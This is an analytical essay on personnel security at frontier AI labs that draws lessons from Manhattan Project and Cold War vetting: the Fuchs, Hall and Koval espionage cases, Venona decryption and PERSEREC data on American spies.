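# Lessons from Cold War Scientist Vetting for Personnel Security at Frontier AI Labs

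## What AI labs must protect, and what Cold War vetting was

Personnel security is how an organization decides whom to trust with sensitive access and checks that those people remain trustworthy. The United States developed much of its system for the atomic bomb program. Starting in 1942, the Army investigated the backgrounds of people working on the weapon, and over the next two decades Congress, two presidents and the Supreme Court turned that wartime practice into a permanent system of background checks, clearances and appeals.

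Frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, now face a related problem, and some have started hiring from the old government security apparatus. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had hired 33 people in 2026 for counterintelligence, the work of detecting and stopping foreign spying, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has recruited from the CIA, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). These recruits know the government's methods, and there are eighty years of evidence on how well those methods worked and how many of them can be used at a private company.

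### Weights and algorithmic secrets

A trained AI model consists of a very large file of numbers, its model weights. Training sets those numbers by running huge quantities of data through thousands of specialized chips. A thief who copies the file gets the model without paying for the training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the US research organization RAND (2024), gave the reported training cost as $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief still needs the model's architecture, or structural plan, which a skilled person might infer from the weights, and enough computing to run the model, which RAND priced at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word). Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a conference talk on protecting data centers, added that a thief can remove any safety training the lab put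 in before release.

Algorithmic secrets are unpublished knowledge of how to build and train better models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up report, lists new model designs, ways of cleaning training data, methods for improving a model after its main training, and techniques for running it cheaply. This knowledge is valuable because better algorithms greatly reduce the computing a model needs. Between 2012 and 2023, they halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Some secrets run to tens of thousands of lines of code, while others fit into a few sentences that a person can memorize. Experts at RAND's workshop thought that even an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism, the basis of most modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or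 a chat at a party.

Stolen weights give a thief a working model immediately, while a stolen training method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. A thief without them could still sell the method to someone better equipped.

Commercial rivals, criminals and governments all have reasons to want one or the other. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, reported a September warning from the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA that China-based AI companies were "distilling" American models, or collecting a model's answers to train another model on them. Distillation doesn't require an insider, so vetting staff won't stop it. Other methods involve getting close to a lab. According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security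 lapses for years, sources say* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October that it had found a recording device planted in an executive conference room. Five people familiar with the matter said that staff had raised security concerns even before ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

An insider threat is the risk that someone with legitimate access steals, leaks or sabotages an asset. It matters especially when the asset is a file. An employee with access is already past the network defenses, locked doors and passwords that an outsider has to get through. Copying also leaves the original in place, so a lab whose weights are stolen may learn of it only from a log entry, or not at all. The size of frontier weights offers some protection, because they run to terabytes and RAND judged that a lab can watch for or block a transfer that large. Ideas that an employee remembers have no comparable protection.

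The twenty experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted consistently ranked human intelligence (bribery, blackmail, planted job candidates, and drawing people out in conversation) as the top threat. Much of their concern was about employees who unintentionally give away information. This is one group's judgment rather than a count of actual thefts, but it suggests that a program built only to catch traitors would miss a good part of the problem.

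### RAND's five security levels

Most arguments about lab security now use a scale from RAND's 2024 report. Each level corresponds to the strongest attacker a system should withstand, and includes the protections of the levels below it.

- SL1 can likely stop amateurs, such as one person with limited skills, a few days and up to $1,000.
- SL2 can likely stop most opportunistic attacks by professionals, such as a capable hacker with several weeks and up to $10,000.
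- SL3 can likely stop criminal syndicates, which might put ten experienced people and up to $1 million into the job, and insiders such as a disgruntled employee.
- SL4 can likely stop most standard operations by leading state-backed groups, on the order of 100 specialists working for a year with up to $10 million.
- SL5 could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states, which might commit 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion.

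The scale does not address insiders until SL3, though RAND noted that they are among the biggest risks to a system at SL2. The scale is based on interviews with 32 experts, who largely agreed about the bottom two levels but disagreed deeply about the top two. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation.

The labs appear to be around the middle of the scale. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied OpenAI and Anthropic, told the Financial Times that neither fully meets SL3 (reported in Mehta 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). Rosen is one outside observer, but Anthropic came close to agreeing in its August 2026 risk report, where it acknowledged that its measures were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against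 state hackers using advanced techniques.

### How American vetting developed

Vetting means looking into a person's background, ties and conduct before or during sensitive work. The Manhattan Project, the wartime program to build the atomic bomb, vetted its workers in a hurry. Workers filled in questionnaires and gave fingerprints, the Army and the FBI searched their own files, and investigators looked more closely at people headed for the most secret jobs. The Army also relied on compartmentalization, giving each person only the information their job required, but Soviet agents still infiltrated the project.

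Congress put vetting into law with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which transferred the bomb program to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The Act created a category called "restricted data", covering the design of atomic weapons and the production of their fuel. This information was secret from the moment it was created, without any official having to classify it. The FBI had to report on a person's character, associations and loyalty before that person could have access. For contractors' staff, the commission also had to find that access would not endanger the country's defense or security.

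Two presidents then extended screening across the civil service. Harry Truman's Executive Order 9835 of March 1947 set up loyalty investigations for federal civilian employees and barred anyone whom officials had reasonable grounds to think disloyal. Dwight Eisenhower replaced it in April 1953 with Executive Order 10450, which required that keeping a person in the job be "clearly consistent with the interests of the national security". Officials now weighed drinking, sexual conduct and vulnerability to blackmail as well as loyalty, and doubts counted against the employee.

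Neither order gave a contractor's engineer much chance to contest a decision against him. William Greene, an executive at a firm that did work for the Navy, lost his clearance and consequently his job in 1953, partly because of statements from people he could not question or identify. The Supreme Court ruled for him in *Greene v. McElroy* in 1959, holding that neither Congress nor the president had authorized such a procedure. Eisenhower responded in February 1960 with Executive Order 10865, which gave contractors' employees a written statement of reasons, a chance to reply, a hearing and, with exceptions for some confidential sources, the right to cross-examine.

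Today's system descends from all of this. A clearance is a government decision that a person may see classified information. An agency or approved contractor must sponsor the applicant, who must be a US citizen, with narrow exceptions. The applicant completes a long questionnaire, the SF-86, and investigators check the answers. In the next step, called adjudication, officials decide whether to grant, refuse or withdraw access under thirteen published guidelines on matters such as foreign influence, money and criminal conduct. Since 2011, agencies that handle classified information have also had to run insider-threat programs. For people who already hold clearances, continuous vetting (ongoing, automated record checks) is replacing periodic investigations every five or ten years.

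### How far the comparison holds

An AI lab can copy this system's procedures far more easily than its powers. As a private employer, it has no right to read intelligence files, and federal law forbids it to discriminate by national origin and, in many cases, by citizenship. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard written with security staff from several labs, propose a "Private SF-86" filled out from sources a company may lawfully consult. They concede that such vetting is "inherently limited" and that labs may need the government's help to reach SL5. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, likewise includes proposals for clearance-like systems inside labs that do no classified work. Lab employees also have less protection, because the hearing rights of 1960 bind the government, while a private American employer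 can generally dismiss a person without a hearing.

The secrets also differ in legal status. Some labs do classified work, but most of what they want to protect is ordinary company property, which isn't covered by anything like the restricted-data rule. A physicist who left Los Alamos, the bomb laboratory, in 1947 could still be imprisoned for revealing its secrets. An AI researcher who leaves a lab is bound by a nondisclosure agreement and trade-secret law, which carries criminal penalties, but can start at a competitor within weeks. California, home to several of the largest labs, has long refused to enforce most noncompete agreements.

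The staff are international as well. Thiergart described an "extremely high proportion" of non-citizens in technical jobs at the labs, some of them perhaps irreplaceable. Good numbers are scarce. Thiergart's one specific figure, a guess of around 70 percent at Elon Musk's company xAI, is for East Asian staff, a group that includes many American citizens. Khawam and Schnabel (2026), in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, argue that labs should vet by individual risk so that they can keep recruiting abroad. The bomb project of the 1940s also depended on refugees from Europe, and Enrico Fermi, who built the first nuclear reactor, was legally an enemy alien for most of 1942.

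The biggest difference is how soon a stolen secret can be used. Soviet agents obtained a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, but the Soviet Union did not test one until August 1949 because it first had to produce the plutonium. More than four fifths of the Manhattan Project's spending went to the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that made the fuel. Copied model weights need no such plants. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, compares their theft to the Nazis receiving an exact duplicate of every bomb built at Los Alamos. Aschenbrenner is arguing for drastic security, but the comparison seems fair on this point. Catching a weight thief a year after the theft is therefore worth much less than catching an atomic spy a year later was.

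Algorithmic secrets are more like the bomb designs, since the recipient still has to build something. They may also lose their value faster. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that some give an advantage for only weeks before others find the same trick or a better one, whereas the basic physics of a 1945 bomb would work just as well today.

The comparison is stronger in other respects. In both cases, a small group of scientists held knowledge that employers competed for and could not quickly replace. Aschenbrenner guessed that only dozens of people at a given lab need the working details of any one breakthrough, although thousands across the labs could access the most important secrets. If he is roughly right, the number of people who need the deepest checks is manageable. Both cases also involve a rival state with a capable intelligence service, the Soviet Union then and chiefly China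 now.

Like the physicists of the early nuclear era, AI researchers are used to discussing their work openly. In 1939 and 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear fission, and Niels Bohr replied that secrecy must never enter physics. Szilard's side won within about a year. AI researchers published most of their important methods until a few years ago, and many still expect to discuss their work at conferences and over dinner. Such habits can change without a government clearance system. Aschenbrenner himself offers the counterexample of quantitative trading firms, where employees mostly keep quiet even though an hour's conversation could reportedly destroy the company's edge.

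Three tests apply to any vetting measure, whether an army or a company adopts it. The first is its effect on leaks, which is hard to observe because neither a spy deterred by a background check nor a spy who was never caught leaves a trace. The second is its effect on talent, meaning the people it turns away, drives out, delays or discourages from applying. Aschenbrenner considers a 10 percent slowdown a small sacrifice for keeping secrets from China, while Thiergart, who also wants SL5, considers US clearance procedures too slow for AI companies to use. The third is fairness to the individual, which depends on whether the person knew the charge, had a real chance to answer it, and lost access because of something they had done rather than a birthplace or a relative.

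## How spies got through Manhattan Project vetting, and how they were found

The Army ran 400,000 background investigations in about three years, according to *CIC Detachment ensures success of Manhattan Project* (Tagg, 2016). That is roughly three times the project's workforce at its peak in mid-1944, because construction workers came and went quickly. The Army's counterintelligence detachment on the project grew from 162 soldiers to 309. Even with civilian help, each soldier would have had to handle something like a thousand checks, so most can only have been searches of files.

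### The wartime check

For most recruits, the check consisted only of a questionnaire, fingerprinting and a search of Army and FBI files. According to the Nuclear Museum, clearance could take several weeks, and investigators sometimes contacted relatives or former employers to resolve suspicions.

Investigators went further if the first search turned up something worrying, or too little to judge by. According to *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a US government history by the National Counterintelligence Center, these cases typically involved scientists and technicians who had recently arrived from abroad, especially from countries under Axis control. A bad result did not necessarily rule someone out. Trained people were scarce, so project leaders weighed the risk a person posed against what that person could contribute. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, put speed above everything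 else.

In November 1946, Groves, who had set the vetting policy, admitted in a letter to David Lilienthal, chairman of the new civilian commission taking over the project, that he had cleared certain people despite "considerable doubt as to their character, associations, and absolute loyalty". Others had started work before their investigations were finished, and damaging information surfaced afterwards. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, reads the letter partly as an attempt to pass on the blame, and Lilienthal pointed out that Groves had kept these people on long after Hiroshima.

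Some of the waivers turned out well. In February 1942 the Navy refused to clear the physicist Arthur Compton, who had signed petitions it considered too radical. Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data* describes how Vannevar Bush, the head of wartime research, overruled the Navy. Bush argued that scientists who might be security risks were perhaps better inside the project, under a secrecy oath and observation, than outside and free to talk. Compton went on to direct the Chicago laboratory where Fermi built the first reactor. Groves also put a scientist's value ahead of doubts in his security file when he cleared J. Robert Oppenheimer to run Los Alamos.

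The screeners were also looking mainly for German, Italian and Japanese agents. *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), written by the staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy after the main arrests, attributes this to the wartime alliance with the Soviet Union. It also lists the division of labor as a reason the spies got in, because the Army investigated people through its own officers and the FBI did not take over until 1947. A further cause was that the Army was trying to hide the project's existence. It therefore had to keep some 200,000 people quiet, and security staff never concentrated on the few hundred who knew enough to give the Soviet Union major help.

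Manhattan Project security officers opened more than 1,000 investigations of suspected subversives, as well as cases on more than 1,500 leaks, about 200 suspected acts of sabotage and about 100 suspected cases of espionage. These totals come from the project's official record, the Manhattan District History, as reported in the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). Most of the leaks seem to have been careless talk. In 1943 several Protestant ministers in the South preached about the energy in uranium-235, and investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

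Soviet intelligence had at least three sources inside Los Alamos. Officials at the time mistakenly believed that quick action had stopped any substantial loss through espionage. Their belief is recorded on a stray page of the same history, described in the Federation of American Scientists' *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*.

### Klaus Fuchs, Allan Nunn May and the British assurances

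Klaus Fuchs did the most damage, and the British had a warning about him on file. He joined the German Communist Party as a physics student in Kiel, then fled the Nazis in 1933 and settled in Britain. The German police later told the British that he had been a party speaker and organizer. British police and MI5, the domestic security service, gave the report little weight because it came from the Gestapo, and the chief constable of Birmingham noted that it might be biased. After Fuchs's trial, Prime Minister Clement Attlee claimed that the authorities had investigated the report and found no support for it, but MI5's files contain no record of such an inquiry.

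The Gestapo's report was true, but discounting it was understandable because the Gestapo had every reason to smear a refugee. Fuchs's politics may have been fairly well known. The writer Rebecca West, whom the Joint Committee quoted, reported that when war broke out a British tribunal accepted his party membership as proof that he was anti-Nazi. The British interned him as an enemy alien in 1940 anyway, shipped him to Canada, and then released him.

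Rudolf Peierls, a physicist at Birmingham, wanted Fuchs to do calculations for the bomb. Officials hesitated and instructed Peierls to tell Fuchs "as little as possible", according to Coldspur's *The Mysterious Affair at Peierls (Part 2)*, a researcher's study of the MI5 files. Peierls objected that Fuchs would be useless unless he knew exactly what the work was for. Fuchs got full clearance and started in May 1941.

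Fuchs then volunteered to spy. In his confession he said that once he learned the purpose of the work, he decided to inform Russia and made contact through a member of the Communist Party. A Soviet intelligence document in Spartacus Educational's *Klaus Fuchs* dates his recruitment to August 1941 and credits the exiled German communist Jürgen Kuczynski with the introduction, while the National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs, atom spy* puts his offer in 1942. By either date he had already passed his check. Even the most rigorous investigation in the spring of 1941 could have uncovered only his communism, because he had not yet started spying.

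Fuchs came to New York in December 1943 with the British scientific mission. The Quebec Agreement of that year committed Britain, Canada and the United States to building the bomb together, and left the method of clearing staff to the agencies involved. The British gave the Americans written assurances that Fuchs was loyal and trustworthy. The Americans did not ask for the evidence behind them because, as the Joint Committee put it, Britain was a sovereign nation. American investigators would also have struggled to check a man who had grown up in Germany. The project's scientists believed almost unanimously that they could not finish the bomb in time without British and Canadian help. Nobody told Groves about the Gestapo report. In January 1944 an MI5 officer reasoned that Fuchs was safer in America because he would find it harder to meet communists there. Groves later came to believe that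 the British had never investigated Fuchs at all.

Wellerstein relates that Groves did interview another member of the mission, the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat, before letting him in. Rotblat had refused to become British or American, and Groves worried that such people would carry bomb secrets around the world after the war. Rotblat left the project in December 1944 and spent much of his life campaigning for disarmament. Groves did not interview Fuchs, who had become a British subject in 1942. Citizenship was easy to check, but in these two cases it was a poor guide to who would give secrets away.

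An AI lab takes a similar risk whenever it gives a contractor's or cloud provider's engineers access because that firm says it has vetted them. The lesson is to ask what the firm checked, what it found and why it dismissed any of those findings.

In New York, Fuchs worked on gaseous diffusion, the method of concentrating uranium-235 later used in the main plant at Oak Ridge. Karl Cohen, who led the theoretical work on the process at Columbia University, told the Joint Committee that Fuchs understood the theory so well that he could have reconstructed the whole program from scattered pieces. From August 1944 Fuchs was at Los Alamos, where the British mission had access to everything, and in June 1945 he gave his courier, a chemist named Harry Gold, a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. His colleagues noticed nothing. He was known for following security rules scrupulously and avoiding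 politics, and his superior Hans Bethe said afterwards that if Fuchs was a spy, "he played his role absolutely perfectly".

Allan Nunn May, a British physicist, joined the Canadian branch of the project after a similar assurance. He had been a committed communist before the war but kept it secret, so there was less for a check to find. Soviet military officers at the embassy in Ottawa knew his politics and sought him out. He gave them a written report on the project and samples of uranium-235 and uranium-233, probably taken from the Chicago laboratory. A third man whom the British vouched for, the Italian-born physicist Bruno Pontecorvo, fled to the Soviet Union in 1950, though nobody has proved that he spied before then.

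### A defector and a printing mistake

May was caught first, within months of his main disclosures. Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected in September 1945 with papers that exposed a spy ring in Canada. British police arrested May early in 1946. He confessed but refused to name his Soviet contact, and received a ten-year sentence.

Gouzenko worked for Soviet military intelligence and could expose only the people it dealt with. By then, the separate state security service was running Fuchs. Elizabeth Bentley, an American courier who went to the FBI in November 1945, named dozens of people, one of whom led agents to Harry Gold in 1947. Gold lied, and the FBI did not discover until 1950 that he had been collecting atomic secrets.

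What exposed Fuchs was Venona, a secret American effort to read Soviet cables that the Army began in 1943. Soviet clerks first turned a message into numbers using a codebook, and then added random digits from a one-time pad, a sheet of key that only the sender and the receiver have and that each uses once. Nobody can break such a cipher if the clerks follow the rules. Early in 1942, however, the Soviet organization that made the pads printed thousands of pages twice. If the clerks had enciphered messages A and B with the same page, an analyst could subtract one from the other, and the key cancelled out:

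(A + key) − (B + key) = A − B

That left the difference between two coded texts, which is hard to read but no longer random. By guessing at stock phrases, the analysts recovered some of the key and slowly rebuilt the codebook. They read all or part of about 3,000 messages, a small share of the total, years after the Soviets had sent them.

In 1949 cables from 1944 pointed to a source in the British mission. One referred to a paper on fluctuations in a diffusion plant, the problem Fuchs had worked on in New York. The FBI passed the lead to the British. MI5 could not use the cables in court, and according to the National Archives its investigation produced no evidence of espionage. Fuchs himself gave his interrogators an opportunity to question him when he told the authorities at Harwell, the British atomic laboratory where he worked, that his father was moving to the Soviet zone of Germany.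 In January 1950, after a series of interviews, he confessed. His conviction and fourteen-year sentence rested entirely on that confession. He had been spying for the better part of eight years.

A private lab has no codebreakers or defectors to identify spies, and a government that learns of a spy from these sources may be reluctant to tell the lab. If the government does tell the lab, it may provide a name but no evidence the lab can show to the person or a court.

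### David Greenglass, Theodore Hall and George Koval

Fuchs described his courier to FBI agents, who arrested Gold in May 1950. Gold's information led them in June to David Greenglass, who had been an Army machinist at Los Alamos. Greenglass had joined the Young Communist League in New York at sixteen and had mixed with communists until he entered the Army. An investigator who asked around his old neighborhood would probably have learned of his communist past. The Soviets' American recruiters chose him because of it.

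Greenglass did not know he was working on an atomic bomb until his wife, Ruth, told him. She had heard this from Julius Rosenberg, who was married to Greenglass's sister Ethel and was recruiting for the Soviets. Greenglass supplied a list of people at Los Alamos who might be willing to spy, and sketches of the molds for the explosive lenses, the shaped charges that squeeze the bomb's plutonium core. His information had modest technical value. A Soviet official asked him for a formula that he didn't have the training to provide, and when Gold suggested a second visit, Gold's superior decided it wasn't worth the trouble. Greenglass pleaded guilty and served less than ten years. His testimony helped convict the Rosenbergs, whom the government executed in 1953. In 2001 he admitted that he had lied under oath about his sister's role.

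Theodore Hall would have been the hardest to screen out because he had hardly any history to investigate. He was an eighteen-year-old Harvard physics student when he arrived at Los Alamos in January 1944, though he had left-wing friends at college. In October 1944, while on leave in New York, he approached Soviet intelligence with the help of a former roommate, Saville Sax. Hall gave the Soviets an early account of implosion, the method of setting off a plutonium bomb, and later a fuller description of the weapon. Near the end of his life, he explained that he had feared an American monopoly of nuclear weapons after the war.

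A cable from November 1944 gave Hall's full name because the Soviets had not yet assigned him a code name. American codebreakers had read it by 1950, and in March 1951 the FBI questioned Hall and Sax. Both denied everything, and the government never charged either of them. Prosecutors had no confession and no witness, so the case would have depended on the decrypted Venona cables, which the government refused to reveal in court. Even if the government had revealed them, a defense lawyer could have challenged a partly decrypted message between two Soviet officials as hearsay. Moscow already knew about Venona from its own agents by then, so keeping it secret protected less than American officials supposed. Hall became a respected biophysicist in Cambridge, England. The government published the cables in 1995, and Hall acknowledged what he had done, in guarded terms, before he died in 1999.

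A more ordinary check might have stopped George Koval. He was an American citizen from Sioux City, Iowa, whose family emigrated to the Soviet Union in 1932. He took a chemistry degree in Moscow, joined Soviet military intelligence and returned to the United States in 1940 under his own name. The Army drafted him in 1943, sent him for technical training and posted him to Oak Ridge as a radiation safety officer, which gave him access to much of the plant. He later worked in Dayton, Ohio, where the project made polonium for the device that starts the bomb's chain reaction. An investigator who checked his past would have found a gap from 1932 to 1940, and perhaps the passport records that explained it. But Koval was a native-born soldier, and the fuller inquiries concentrated on people from abroad.

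Koval left for the Soviet Union in 1948, before anyone caught him. The FBI investigated him in the 1950s and kept the case secret. Most historians first heard of him in November 2007, when Vladimir Putin made him a Hero of the Russian Federation, nearly two years after his death. How much his reports contributed is still uncertain.

In 1951 the Joint Committee listed only Fuchs, May and Greenglass as people with access to atomic secrets who had definitely passed them to the Soviet Union. Its case list leaves out Hall and Koval. In 2019 historians identified another Soviet source at Los Alamos, the Army engineer Oscar Seborer, so the known total is a minimum.

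### How much time the Soviet Union saved

The first estimates of how much time the spies saved the Soviet program came from people still in shock. The Joint Committee concluded that Fuchs, Pontecorvo, Greenglass and May had together advanced it by at least eighteen months. Groves and Oppenheimer each thought that Fuchs alone might have saved it a year. *New York Times* science reporter William Laurence guessed at least three years and possibly ten.

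Historians with access to Soviet sources have given lower estimates of the time espionage saved. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) estimates that it saved the Soviet Union between one and two years. The bomb the Soviet Union tested in August 1949 was a copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki, but in 1951 its scientists tested a lighter and more powerful design of their own, which roughly indicates when they would have had a bomb without any help.

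Soviet scientists were short of uranium, which stolen documents could not supply. The larger estimates of the time espionage saved tend to be based on the assumption that the design was the hard part. Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief who supervised the program, distrusted the intelligence and had scientists check it, which used up some of the time it saved. The stolen material probably helped most by showing which approaches to avoid. The Americans had built three plants to separate uranium-235, each using a different process, and after the war they relied almost entirely on gaseous diffusion. The Soviets knew from Fuchs to concentrate on that process, but they struggled for years to make it work.

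### What the security system may have prevented

Germany and Japan learned very little about the bomb program. Project leaders found no Axis espionage against it and no confirmed case of enemy sabotage. This is weak evidence on its own, because the same officials were just as confident that they had stopped the Soviets. Better evidence comes from ten German nuclear scientists held at Farm Hall, a country house in England. Hidden microphones recorded their disbelief at the news of Hiroshima, which would not have surprised them if a German spy had gained even a fraction of Fuchs's access.

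Vetting may not deserve the credit for keeping German spies out. The FBI had broken up the main German spy ring in the United States in 1941, before the Army took over the bomb project. Germany also had little to offer the physicists, many of whom had fled it. The Soviet Union, whose spies did get in, was an ally and had admirers in the laboratories. This contrast suggests that the number of people willing to spy mattered at least as much as the quality of the vetting.

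The press kept quiet too. In June 1943 the Office of Censorship asked editors and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy or a list of materials that included uranium and plutonium. Compliance was voluntary, and the Army read some 370 newspapers and 70 magazines to check. A few stories slipped through, including a Washington Post column about a half-billion-dollar secret project in Washington State, but the censors had them withdrawn before they spread far. Silence could also reveal secret work, however. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on fission, concluded that the research had become secret, and wrote to Stalin. Competitors can make the same inference when an AI lab stops publishing on a topic.

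People often say that Manhattan Project vetting failed, and it plainly did badly with the few hundred people who mattered most. Fuchs, May and Hall were all in or near that group, which works out to about one spy per hundred people, an alarming rate. But the failures were of different kinds. The British had the key fact about Fuchs and misjudged it, a failure of adjudication. Nobody seems to have looked hard at Greenglass or Koval, and there was little to find about Hall.

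A stricter rule would also have had drawbacks. Barring everyone with communist ties would have excluded Oppenheimer as well as Fuchs and Greenglass, and the Navy's standard would have excluded Compton. Losing Fuchs would have hurt the work in New York less than his talent suggests. Manson Benedict, who headed process development at the company designing the diffusion plant, told the Joint Committee that the British group's studies there were helpful but that none was vital. At Los Alamos, however, Bethe counted Fuchs among the most valuable men in his division.

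The number of spies the Army's vetting stopped is almost impossible to determine. Even a full list of the people it turned away would not show this, since nearly everyone who fails a loyalty check would never have spied. *An Administrative History of Personnel Security Programs in the Atomic Energy Commission* (Wulf, 1976) describes an earlier wartime search for disloyal federal employees that sifted several thousand complaints and ended in 36 dismissals. The officials in charge called the results "utterly disproportionate to the resources expended". There could have been few disloyal employees to find, or the search could have been poor. Wulf suggests one reason it may have been poor, which is that officials did not regard most communist-front organizations as "subversive" under the law that funded the search. Bentley's revelations in 1945 also point to a poor search, because several of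 the people she named had held federal jobs throughout it.

Some suspects lost their access during the war, including employees at Berkeley and Chicago. One was the Chicago chemist Clarence Hiskey, whom the FBI and Army intelligence identified as a Soviet spy, according to Klehr and Haynes in *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy*. He was never tried for espionage. The laboratories had already hired these people when investigators came across them by watching known communists and Soviet officials.

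The best evidence about deterrence would come from the Soviet side, and a little exists. In the 1990s Alexander Vassiliev, a former KGB officer, copied extracts from Soviet intelligence files. They include complaints from Moscow that its officers in America had found too few sources on the bomb, so recruiting was evidently difficult. But the files do not separate the effect of background checks from that of guards, surveillance, or the rule that each worker should know only one piece of the job. They also concern people the Soviets had to seek out, whereas Fuchs and Hall approached the Soviets themselves.

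## Who has stolen secrets since, and what gave them away

The Manhattan Project had only a handful of known spies, too few to say what a typical one looks like. For the decades since, the best public source is a dataset kept by PERSEREC, the Defense Department's personnel security research center. The Pentagon set up the center in 1986 after the arrest of John Walker, a Navy radioman who had spied for twenty years. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) uses the dataset to study 209 Americans who committed espionage or closely related crimes.

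### Americans who spied, 1947 to 2015

PERSEREC's researchers used press reports, biographies and published case histories to compile a set of American citizens who had spied. They counted people convicted of spying or trying to spy, and unregistered agents of foreign governments. They also counted people who defected, died or received immunity before a trial, and people who pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, if the evidence of espionage was clear. Herbig grouped them by when they began spying rather than when the FBI caught them.

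| | Began 1947–1979 (68 people) | Began 1980–1989 (74 people) | Began 1990–2015 (67 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteered | 51% | 64% | 59% |
| Held a clearance when they began | 75% | 68% | 55% |
| Born in the United States | 79% | 84% | 66% |
| Main motive: money | 44% | 63% | 37% |
| Main motive: divided loyalties | 22% | 18% | 35% |
| Main motive: a grievance | 17% | 7% | 15% |
| Main motive: coercion | 7% | 0% | 0% |
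| Had foreign business or professional connections | 18% | 19% | 58% |
| Received no payment | 35% | 60% | 68% |

"Divided loyalties" covers both ideology and attachment to another country, so a committed communist and an immigrant helping their home country appear in the same row.

More than half of the 209 volunteered, as Fuchs and Hall had. Volunteers most often began by contacting a foreign embassy, even though the press had widely reported that the FBI watches the embassies they were likely to approach. The 1980s group included many young enlisted men who wanted quick money and were bad at spying. The FBI or military investigators stopped 39 percent of that group before they passed anything on.

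About two thirds of the 209 held a clearance when they started, so the government had already investigated them and judged them trustworthy. Another 62 had no clearance. A third of those worked through an accomplice who had access, and ten relied on what they remembered from an old job. Robert Hoffman, a Navy submarine specialist, retired in 2011 and then wrote down secret material from memory for a man he believed was Russian. He still knew the secrets after he lost access to the documents, and labs have the same problem when people who know algorithmic secrets leave.

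Foreign birth was a weak guide to who would spy, even out of loyalty to another country or cause. Of the 65 people who had divided loyalties as a main or secondary motive, 31 were born in the United States. Walter Kendall Myers, a State Department analyst who spied for Cuba for three decades, was a great-grandson of Alexander Graham Bell. He and his wife, Gwendolyn, took no money, and Fidel Castro gave them a medal.

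Coercion was the main motive for only five people, all of whom began spying before 1980. Eisenhower's 1953 order had told officials to weigh vulnerability to blackmail. The number may be small because the danger was always slight, or because officials had already removed the people whom a foreign service might have blackmailed.

### What a list of known spies leaves out

Some spies in the dataset became publicly known only decades after they began. Cuba recruited Marta Velazquez, a lawyer who later worked for several US agencies, in 1983, and her case became public in 2013. Others must still be missing from the data. The share who spied for five years or more fell from 37 percent in the first group to 18 percent in the last, which Herbig calls heartening, but the true fall may be much smaller. Someone who began in 2012 could not have spied for five years by 2015, and the most successful recent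 spies are the least likely to be in the data.

Changes in what prosecutors charge also explain part of the shift in the table. Nearly everyone in the first two groups committed what Herbig calls classic espionage, passing controlled national security information to a foreign government. The share fell to 78 percent in the last group because prosecutors had begun to pursue more leakers (such as Edward Snowden, the National Security Agency contractor), unregistered foreign agents, export violators and thieves of trade secrets. Those offenses often require no clearance and often involve foreign contacts.

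The most serious gap is the lack of a comparison group. To know whether foreign connections, debts or grievances predict spying, researchers need to know how common they are among people who held similar jobs and never spied. Without that, they can't turn the percentages into risks. For example, a third of the most recent spies were naturalized citizens, but we can't judge how risky naturalized citizens are without knowing their share of the people with access. The set also covers only citizens, so we can't use it to learn whether foreign nationals steal more often than Americans do.

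Researchers also had to infer the motives from published accounts, and sometimes the only evidence was what a spy said after the arrest. Money in particular can matter to a spy for reasons other than what it buys. The CIA officer Aldrich Ames, for example, later told an interviewer that the money proved he was not a failure.

### How the FBI found them

Surveillance and tips account for about three fifths of known detection methods in each period. Herbig warns that these figures are based on limited data, because agencies hide how they catch spies and sometimes falsify the public account.

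Existing surveillance caught some people. Randy Jeffries was a messenger for a Washington firm that transcribed congressional testimony. He had no clearance, and he had lost an earlier job as an FBI clerk and spent several years in drug rehabilitation. Two months after starting, he took home classified pages he was supposed to tear up, then called the Soviet Military Office and went there. The FBI saw him arrive, and its agents posed as Soviets to arrest him. The firm had been lying to government auditors about how it handled secret papers.

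Harold Nicholson, a CIA officer who began selling secrets to Russia in June 1994, was caught by routine monitoring. He did not pass a regular polygraph test in October 1995. Investigators then looked at his travel and finances, and the FBI arrested him in November 1996.

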